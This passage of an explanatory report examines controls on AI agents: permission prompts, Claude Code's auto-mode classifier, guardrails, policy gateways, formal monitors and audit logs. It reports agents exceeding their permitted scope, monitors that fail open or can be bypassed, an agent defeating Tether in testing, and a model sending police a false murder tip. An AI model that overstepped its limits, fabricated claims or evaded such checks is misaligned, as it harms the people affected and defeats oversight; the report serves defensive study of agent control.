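A sandbox can remove prompts without removing the limit, because the agent has to ask only before going outside the permitted folders and network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people judge the remaining prompts any better, but the testers caught more of the dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts, which gives some reason to expect it. The shop can apply the same idea by letting refunds under $100 through and sending the manager only the larger ones, with the amount and the order on the screen.

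### A classifier in place of the person

The other way to reduce prompts is to let a model answer them, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic released this mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and Team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283. Unless someone changes that setting, a classifier now decides where Claude Code used to show the user a permission prompt.

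Auto mode holds the action while the classifier decides. A developer's deny rules and explicit ask rules apply first. In the design Anthropic described in March, a fast first check makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second check reasons about the case and can overrule the first. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain planted instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

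The second check makes auto mode more convenient but less safe. In Anthropic's March tests, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Adding the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are based on just 52 actions, so the true rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

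In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Its block rate did not change with session length. On a set of attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to defeat it, auto mode missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

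Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with a model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of people and tasks in each group.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test AI agents against planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so this result reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's. The test is more informative about Auto-review, Codex's equivalent of auto mode. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 6% with Auto-review.

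These comparisons are with users who approve prompts without careful review. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Automatic approval did much worse when the user's request was ambiguous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents the 128 ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues had used to test auto mode. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments without specifying whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved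 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised actions. These rates cover only actions that reached a checker, so they leave out any edits that Claude Code allows without consulting its classifier.

Claude Code's checker was also inconsistent. It evaluated the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. No checker could have known those rules, but an attentive human approver might have, and this is the main advantage of having one. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the recorded actions.

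| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with one. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

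Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users will leave things out, and the researchers didn't test partial statements.

Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. Claude Code's and Qwen Code's checkers don't read tool output, so when an agent cancels a job by its number, they may be unable to tell whose job it is. Codex's checker rates each action on how well the user's request authorises it and on how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

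## What do gateways, guardrail classifiers and policy engines enforce?

*Guardrails and human review* warns that applications built with OpenAI's developer tools don't inherit Auto-review, the checker in Codex, so developers have to add review and enforcement to their own harness. Much of what they can add is called a "guardrail", a term that covers three different mechanisms. A classifier scores text, for example for signs of an attack. A rule engine compares a proposed tool call with written rules. A gateway carries calls from the harness to the tools and can block them.

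### One refund, three guardrails

Suppose the shop puts a classifier, often a language model, in front of its agent. When the letter about the torn coat arrives, the harness sends it to the classifier, which scores it for planted instructions. If the score is too high, the harness stops the run. An honest letter gets a low score, and the agent can then refund $400, because the classifier doesn't compare the amount with the limit.

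If the classifier breaks, the outcome depends on the surrounding code. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its library of ready-made checks explains that, by default, a check that can't run reports no violation and the application continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it fails open. A stricter mode raises an error instead. In the default mode, a mistyped model name in the settings could disable the shop's attack detection while letters kept going through. A timeout would presumably be handled like other errors.

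A rule engine receives the call itself, with the tool's name and the amount. It blocks the call because 400 is over the limit of 100, and the harness gives the model the reason, so the agent can refer the customer to a manager. Rule engines can fail open too. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a 2026 study of such checks by Reddy, Challaram and Basu, the harness let a call proceed if the check itself crashed, so that bugs in the checks wouldn't block legitimate work. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends blocking the call whenever a review times out or becomes unavailable.

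With a gateway, the harness sends the refund call to the gateway instead of to the payment tool. If the gateway refuses the call, the payment tool never receives it. If the gateway crashes and the call has no other route, the call can't reach the payment tool, so the gateway fails closed. If only the rule engine behind the gateway crashes, the gateway's code determines whether the call goes through.

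Timeouts are harder to handle because a harness that has waited 30 seconds for a reply can't determine whether the gateway is still evaluating the request or has forwarded the refund and lost the answer. If the harness tries again, the customer may be refunded twice, for a total of $800, unless the processor detects the repeated request.

### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK, its framework for building agents, has guardrails for inputs, outputs and tools. By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. If the shop's classifier takes two seconds and the agent requests the refund after one, the processor may pay before the harness stops the run, in which case the guardrail is a record-only control for that refund.

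Running the checks in parallel with the agent saves time, and for a chatbot without tools, late detection wastes little more than computation. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the guardrail. Even then, an input guardrail checks only the user's initial request, and only for the first agent in a workflow. If the agent later opens a web page containing planted instructions, the input guardrail doesn't check it.

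An output guardrail checks the final answer after the tools have run, so it can hold back a reply that contains a customer's address but can't stop a refund that a tool has already issued.

A tool guardrail fits the refund limit better, because it runs before each call to the tool it wraps and can reject the call. But it covers only functions the developer has defined as tools. OpenAI says these guardrails don't run on its hosted tools or on the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a computer. If the shop's agent also has the shell tool, a tool guardrail on refunds has the same gap as the check in the harness. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

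### Products that check tool calls

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway and a policy engine as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. The gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything by default, according to AWS, and the customer permits particular calls by writing rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. If one rule permits a call and another forbids it, the rule that forbids it takes priority. If the shop's only rule permitted the refund tool for amounts up to $100, the gateway would refuse the $400 call.

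Two settings determine whether these refusals take effect. The policy engine can either enforce its decisions or only log them, and each policy also has its own mode, which AWS sets to active unless the customer chooses logging. Logging lets a team test a rule before it can block anyone's work. But if the team forgets to switch to enforcement, the control keeps logging without blocking anything, and a reviewer can't tell this from the rules alone because they are the same in both modes.

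AWS stresses that the check runs outside the agent's code, so a mistake in that code can't remove it. However, the check covers only actions that go through the gateway. AgentCore Policy therefore becomes an enforcing gate for refunds when the agent has no key of its own that the processor would accept, or no network route to the processor except through the gateway. Either condition would be enough if it held perfectly, but having both is safer because keys turn up in unexpected files, as one did at PocketOS. The agent and its operator must also be unable to change the rules or switch them from blocking to logging.

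Microsoft (2026) released its free Agent Governance Toolkit in April as seven packages that developers can install separately. The policy engine works with several agent frameworks, and a developer can add or remove it by changing a few lines of configuration, so in its simplest form it is a bypassable control. To make it a gate, a team would have to run it where neither the agent nor its operator can alter it, and block every route to the tools that avoids it. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, the toolkit's HTTP gateway checked only HTTP tool calls.

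Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes the toolkit's policy engine as stateless, meaning that it evaluates each action without reference to earlier ones. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* confirms that the toolkit doesn't detect when individually allowed actions form a malicious sequence. It can stop an agent from calling a file-deletion tool, but it doesn't detect planted instructions that corrupt the agent's reasoning.

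A smaller company, Pheo, makes a rule engine called OATS that runs as a hook on the agent's own machine. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), a paper from Pheo, describes how OATS sorts each command into one of 33 classes by its likely consequences, without using a language model. Taneja and Weber tested it with 53 downloadable sets of agent instructions that a public registry had approved. The agent attempted a restricted action with 23 of them, and OATS stopped it every time.

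That test included no attempts to evade OATS. When Taneja and Weber rewrote known risky commands in equivalent forms, OATS recognised 52% of them, with each rewriting technique weighted equally. It recognised none of the actions they split across several commands. They also acknowledge that an agent with access to the machine's command line could disable the hook.

NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit mainly for conversational systems, and OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. Researchers classify NeMo Guardrails in different ways. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lists it among systems that enforce written rules deterministically, while Reddy and colleagues cite it as an example of screening text after the model has responded. A buyer would need to ask which of its checks a given deployment uses and whether any of them runs before a tool call. *Tether* (Sistla,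 Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell as relying on stateless allowlists. Such a list can be a gate for each connection it refuses, as long as the agent can't leave the sandbox or edit the list.

The table classifies these controls for the shop's refund.

| Control | What it examines | Class in its basic form | What would make it an enforcing gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI input guardrail, default mode | The user's first message | Record-only if the refund finishes first; otherwise bypassable | Nothing, for the refund limit; in blocking mode it can stop a run from starting |
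| OpenAI tool guardrail | Each call to the refund function | Bypassable | No other tool can reach the processor with a valid key, and the operator can't remove the check |
| AgentCore Policy, enforcing | Calls through the gateway | Bypassable if the agent has another route | No other usable key or network route, and protected settings |
| AgentCore Policy, logging | The same calls | Record-only | Switching both settings to enforcement, plus the conditions above |
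| Microsoft's policy engine | Actions that the framework passes to it | Bypassable | A separate, protected process on the only route to the tools |
| Pheo's OATS | Commands that reach its hook | Bypassable | Protection by the operating system, and no route around the hook |

### What a monitor can decide in principle

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a single run of a program and stop it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a policy where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing that happens later can undo it.

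"Never refund more than $100" and "after reading a customer's card details, never send email outside the company" are both safety properties. To enforce the second rule, the monitor has to record whether the agent has read the details, and it can then refuse the first email addressed outside the company. A stateless engine can't enforce this rule unless another component supplies that record.

Other reasonable policies fall outside this class. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is an example of a liveness property. The agent never definitely violates it, because it could always pay later. A deadline would let the monitor detect a late payment, but blocking other actions wouldn't get the customer paid.

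A monitor also can't exactly enforce policies that compare different runs. Suppose the shop wants the agent's public replies to reveal nothing about a customer's medical history. Testing that exactly requires knowing what the agent would have written if the history had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every public reply after the agent opens a medical record, but that also blocks harmless replies. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their own monitor.

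### Writing rules about earlier steps

FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to any later ones it may have influenced. Developers write rules about the graph in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases.

One rule denies an email if it goes to an outside address and depends on both untrusted content and sensitive data. Two more pairs of rules spread the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along the links. For example, an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, then reads an internal file, then tries to email the supplier. Each step could be legitimate by itself, but FORGE blocks the email because both labels reach it.

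In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, a prompt warning the model not to leak data did not prevent the leak in any of five trials. FORGE prevented it in all five trials in every configuration tested, and the agent could still email an ordinary internal report.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every action passes through its checks (complete mediation) and the graph correctly records the events and influences that the rules mention. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that use another channel until a developer adds a check there.

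The rules must also express what the user wants. FORGE can use a language model to translate English rules into Datalog, but the translation may omit or misstate a condition. FORGE's developers recommend checking that every requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule matches a requirement. AWS can also generate Cedar policies from plain English, so its customers should check those policies the same way.

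*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with permissions that run out. In its main example, an agent may send a colleague, Alice, one email containing the public parts of a private report. Under the rules, the text must come from a tool that removes the private fields, the address must come from a particular directory lookup, and the agent must have one attempt left.

Agenra uses up the attempt before it calls the email tool and doesn't restore the attempt if the tool fails. In the shop, this would prevent a second $400 refund after a timeout. But if the first refund had never gone through, the customer would have to wait for a staff member to resolve it.

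Permissions like these are hard to revise. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. Agenra tries the agent's permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file and the agent deletes A first, that deletion uses up the widened permission. The agent can then delete A a second time, which the original permissions forbade, but it can no longer delete B.

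A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't always prevent such losses. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. When the agent asks to delete A, the monitor must use up one of them without knowing whether the agent will next need B or C. Whichever it uses, the agent may need that same permission for its next step, and the task will then fail.

Agenra therefore checks proposed revisions with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test it. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the required tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's email limit to two preserves every task that worked before, but it also permits a second email.

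The proofs about revisions assume that the monitor handles one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under the old and new rules. Agenra also depends on the correctness of the Python code that translates the rules and calls the tools. Agenra doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so it shouldn't run in the same process as an agent that can execute such code.

Tether, from a team mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, applies history-based rules to shell commands. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It uses the system calls to work out which files the command read, copied or uploaded. If the rules allow these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

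In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory into the same file, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because copying in the inventory gave the file a "sensitive" label. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their test policy for runs of any length. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs concern Tether's summary of each action, so the guarantees hold only if Tether translates system calls into those summaries correctly, which the team tested but didn't prove. An AI agent instructed to defeat an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts. After the team fixed the faults the agent found, the rate fell to zero in a test of only ten tasks.

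On two sets of recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. These totals exclude sessions with actions Tether couldn't trace or model, such as background processes and database queries. The team refined its rules by running them on the benchmark's sessions, so the results don't show how well rules written in advance would work.

### Checks that help the agent succeed

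Fixed checks can improve an agent's work as well as restrict it. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark that Khan used. The agent helps simulated customers change or cancel bookings, and the benchmark checks the final database. The airline's written policy forbids some changes, but its tools carry out any valid request. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without an error message.

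The researchers added four short checks that didn't use a language model. They blocked cancellations that broke the fare rules, wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hadn't read. When a check blocked a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where at least one check refused a call.

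In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without the checks handled this task correctly at most once in 16 attempts. With the checks, they succeeded all 16 times, because the cancellation check used the booking record instead of the customer's claims.

The cancellation check was right about all 161 calls it refused, while the baggage check was right about only 2 of 42. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all the gain to the cancellation check, but their test of removing one check at a time from a set of five only weakly supports this. Removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate by two points. Removing any of the others raised it by three to six points, even the passenger check, which had made no wrong refusals. Some of these differences may be due to chance. A correct refusal can also leave an agent stuck. In one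 task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and never found a permitted solution.

The researchers wrote the checks and tested them on the same tasks. They didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked just as well. Part of the benefit may come from the explanation that accompanies each refusal, as it did with ActPlane.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, also improved with the checks, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* independently supports this finding. On the same airline tasks, FORGE raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

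Neither FORGE nor Reddy and colleagues' checks helped much on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. FORGE's average gain was about one point. Reddy and colleagues' checks slightly reduced success on eight tasks, largely because of a bug. A separate rule engine is most useful when the system that makes the change doesn't enforce the policy itself.

### Can a fallible filter be a security boundary?

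Some researchers argue that a guardrail that depends on a model's judgement shouldn't count as a security boundary. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* points to studies in which attackers adapted their text until it got past classifiers and models trained to resist attacks. A classifier that catches 99% of known attacks may still miss new ones from someone who can keep trying. A fixed refund limit of 100 doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks a refund of 400 however the customer's letter is worded.

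Sistla and colleagues make a similar case against model-based monitors. On the coding sessions they used to test Tether, a version of Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless sessions. When given Tether's rules, it caught 89.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sessions. It sometimes reached different verdicts on the same session. The comparison favours Tether because a team mostly from Google tested a rival's product, using sessions that Tether could fully trace and rules refined on the same benchmarks. Its inconsistent verdicts are still a weakness of auto mode, and Yang and colleagues found the same problem in Claude Code's checker.

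The argument for using imperfect filters is that they reduce harm with drawbacks that many users will accept. FORGE's own results are some of the best evidence for this. They come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to divert an agent from its task. The agent was GPT-4o, and every configuration below also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
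|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules about where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The filter in the second row uses a model to identify which tools the user's request needs and removes the others. It stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded before, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with either set of FORGE rules. A company whose agent drafts travel plans might reasonably prefer the filter. A bank might accept fewer completed tasks with FORGE rules to reduce the attack success rate from 3.1% to under 1%, or might instead put limits in its payment system. The filter can't help when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task needs.

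Filters can also judge things that fixed rules can't express, such as the content of a permitted edit, which Argus doesn't check. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of sessions on one of their benchmarks and 22% on the other required a language model to inspect the content. They suggest pairing Tether with trusted classifiers for such cases, but its guarantees would then depend on the classifiers being right.

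The two kinds of check can work together in one product. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's blog post, puts AWS's content classifier inside a Cedar rule at the gateway. The gateway then enforces the classifier's verdict, even if it is wrong. The example includes a rule called BlockViolence and another called AllowAllBase. As its name suggests, AllowAllBase permits everything else, so the gateway no longer refuses by default.

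An attacker who fools a classifier can do less damage if the classifier can only forbid actions, not permit them. Suppose the shop's fixed rule permits refunds up to $100, and a classifier can forbid any that look suspicious. If an attacker fools the classifier, a $90 refund may go out wrongly, but the gateway still refuses one for $400. If refunds instead need only the classifier's approval, the same mistake can release any amount.

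## When is an audit log enough?

If a fooled classifier lets a wrong $90 refund through, the shop can still find and correct the mistake, provided the refund was logged and somebody reads the log. Auditors call this kind of check a detective control, because it finds an error or fraud after it happens. A preventive control stops one beforehand. For example, requiring two people to sign each cheque is preventive, while comparing the month's cheques with the bank statement is detective. A careful business uses both, since the two people who sign may be stealing together.

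### Accountability at one remove

The computer scientist Butler Lampson made a stronger case for records in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004). Many burglars could get past an ordinary door lock, and Lampson argued that they stay away in large part because they might get caught. He sorted defences into five strategies: keep everybody out, keep intruders out, let them in but limit what they can do, undo the damage, and catch and punish whoever did it. The last two depend on records. In later work Lampson called this approach retroactive security and pointed to banking, which relies more on reversing bad transactions than on vaults. He also thought access control had a persistent weakness, because refusing access gets in the way of people's work and they respond by loosening the controls too far.

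The part about undoing damage largely applies to agents too, because a bank can reverse a mistaken transfer whether a clerk or a program requested it.

Punishment is harder to carry over, because a language model loses nothing when someone reads the log. The operator can lose money and customers and perhaps be sued, so accountability can still work indirectly, by giving the operator a reason to narrow the agent's permissions and check what it did. But deterrence works by influencing choices, and an operator often doesn't choose the particular action that causes the harm. Crane had good reason to protect PocketOS's database and still lost it, through a token created for another job. An operator's liability also does little for a victim whose loss is larger than the operator can pay.

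Records can also change an agent's later behaviour through a developer, who can correct the prompt, remove a credential or retrain the model after finding a bad action in the log. The effect resembles that of punishment, but only if someone finds the action.

### What an auditor needs from the record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before anyone can use it to hold a person or company responsible. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and emails the result. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues derive five requirements from those questions. The last column of the table applies them to the shop.

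| Requirement | Auditor's question | How the shop's refund log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists every refund but leaves out the amounts |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows a $90 refund but not the $400 attempt that a check refused a minute earlier |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for a manager's approval |
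| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that called the refund tool but not whoever assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The agent or the staff can edit it |

For the first requirement, Nian and colleagues separately measure how many actions appear in the log and how many of the necessary fields are preserved for each one. A log that contains only "refund tool called" can score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

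The second requirement matters because the same final action can have an innocent or a suspicious history. Suppose a policy check blocks an email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent wrote an acceptable email at the first attempt or kept trying until one was approved. A log that shows no retry is also ambiguous, because the agent may not have retried or the retry may not have been recorded. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

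For the third, Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval". Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied or that it violated the rule, or the log may be insufficient to tell. Each rule needs certain fields, here the amount and the approval. They prove that if one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, the log is always insufficient. The proof is short because the result follows from their definition of a decidable rule. In practice, however many refunds the shop logs, it can't use the log to show that managers approved the large ones unless the entries record approvals. The definition is somewhat too strict, because it counts the rule as undecidable even on a day with no refund above $100, when the amounts alone show that the agent complied.

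If the shop logged everything the agent did with customers, it would create a large new store of personal data, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to limit the personal data they keep. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

### Chains, signatures and missing entries

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels. At level 0, someone can change an entry without being detected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

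A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and for a good function nobody can in practice find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the one before:

h₄ = H(entry 4, h₃)

Suppose someone changes entry 3 in the shop's log from $400 to $40. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches the value used to compute h₄, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. But a person who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every later hash. The shop therefore has to keep a recent hash where that person can't reach it, for example by sending it to an outside accountant every evening.

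The logging program can sign each entry, or each batch, with a private key so that an intruder without the key can't forge a replacement. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature proves only which key signed the entry, though. If the harness holds the key and has a bug, it can sign an entry that records a $400 refund as $40.

Neither method shows that the log is complete. If a refund goes out by a route that the logging code doesn't cover, the next recorded refund takes the next place in the chain, and every hash and signature is still valid. Someone can also delete the last ten entries and leave a valid, shorter chain, which an auditor can detect only with a saved hash from one of the deleted entries. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from the time of signing, and that anyone could have altered the entries before then.

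To test for missing entries, the shop needs a second record from a source that neither the agent nor the harness controls. If the processor's monthly statement lists 212 refunds and the shop's log lists 209, three refunds are missing from the log. Toyoda and colleagues used the same method, comparing each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. The processor is therefore the best place to record refunds as well as to cap them.

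### Logging and blocking in one place

A program that checks tool calls before they run can also record them. Nian and colleagues show that this adds little overhead, using Aegis, a checker that some of them helped to build. Aegis examines the arguments of each tool call for signs of risk and compares the call with written rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry with the arguments, the output and the decision.

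Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay it added was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by 23.1 milliseconds or less. By comparison, a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

The timing is the most convincing of these results. The 48 attacks were a chosen set, and even if they had been a random sample of what attackers do, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Like any check on tool calls, Aegis misses actions that don't go through those calls, and its log omits them too. Its log entries identify the program that made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

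The paper's other evidence is weaker. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which Nian and colleagues treat as a sign that the projects couldn't support an audit, though they acknowledge the scan didn't measure logging directly. When they used a newer version of the scanner on another agent platform, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, so the 617 findings may include many false alarms too.

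Nian and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could work without logs, using a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it assigned 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method can suggest which agent wrote a paragraph, but it can't recover unrecorded details such as the amount of a refund. The researchers built all three tools themselves and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

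### What a delay costs

Even a complete, signed log limits a loss only if someone acts on it in time. Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent refund $400 to customers who are owed $100, once an hour, day and night. Each uncorrected mistake costs the shop $300. In one version of the shop, the processor pays refunds immediately and the customers keep the money. In the other, the processor holds each refund for 48 hours, during which staff can correct it for $2 worth of their time. Both shops log everything, and the staff stop the agent and correct what they can as soon as they read the log.

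| Delay before staff read the log | Wrong refunds | Loss if refunds go out at once | Loss if refunds wait 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | $300 | $2 |
| 1 day | 24 | $7,200 | $48 |
| 7 days | 168 | $50,400 | $36,096 |
| 72 days | 1,728 | $518,400 | $504,096 |

In general, if the agent makes r mistakes an hour, staff find them after D hours, each one stays reversible for W hours, undoing it costs u, and failing to undo it costs c, then

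loss = r × u × min(D, W) + r × c × max(D − W, 0)

W is zero for payments that go out immediately. While the delay is shorter than the window, the log reduces the loss to almost nothing. After 48 hours, the savings from the waiting period stop growing at $14,304, and the two shops lose money at the same rate.

Even when payments are irreversible, the log has some value if the agent keeps repeating a mistake, because reading it an hour sooner prevents one more $300 mistake. But a single action can also cause the whole loss, as when PocketOS lost its database to one request. If an agent makes one irreversible payment and stops, the loss is the same whether somebody reads the log after an hour or after 72 days.

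Staff who check a random 1% of refunds as they are logged have only a 38% chance of picking one of the 48 wrong refunds before the first of them is paid, and they still have to recognise the error. An automatic alert on any refund above $100 would catch the first one, but a shop that can write that alert can usually enforce the same condition as a limit.

A log is the better choice when mistakes are rare, cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose the agent also sorts 1,000 orders a day into categories and gets one wrong, which an employee can correct for $2. Asking a person to approve each category, at ten seconds apiece, would take nearly three hours a day.

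### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a police tip form. The model wrote in the form that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

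Anthropic had told its Claude model not to buy anything, use or open accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. Anthropic conceded in its report that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The limit was only an instruction, and it didn't clearly cover the false tip.

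Anthropic's test logs recorded the model's tip from the start, but Anthropic did not find it there until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police, whom the tip could have misled, on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. When the police looked, they found the tip in their website's files, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) describes. Both organisations had held evidence of the tip for weeks, but it was the spam label that kept it from detectives.

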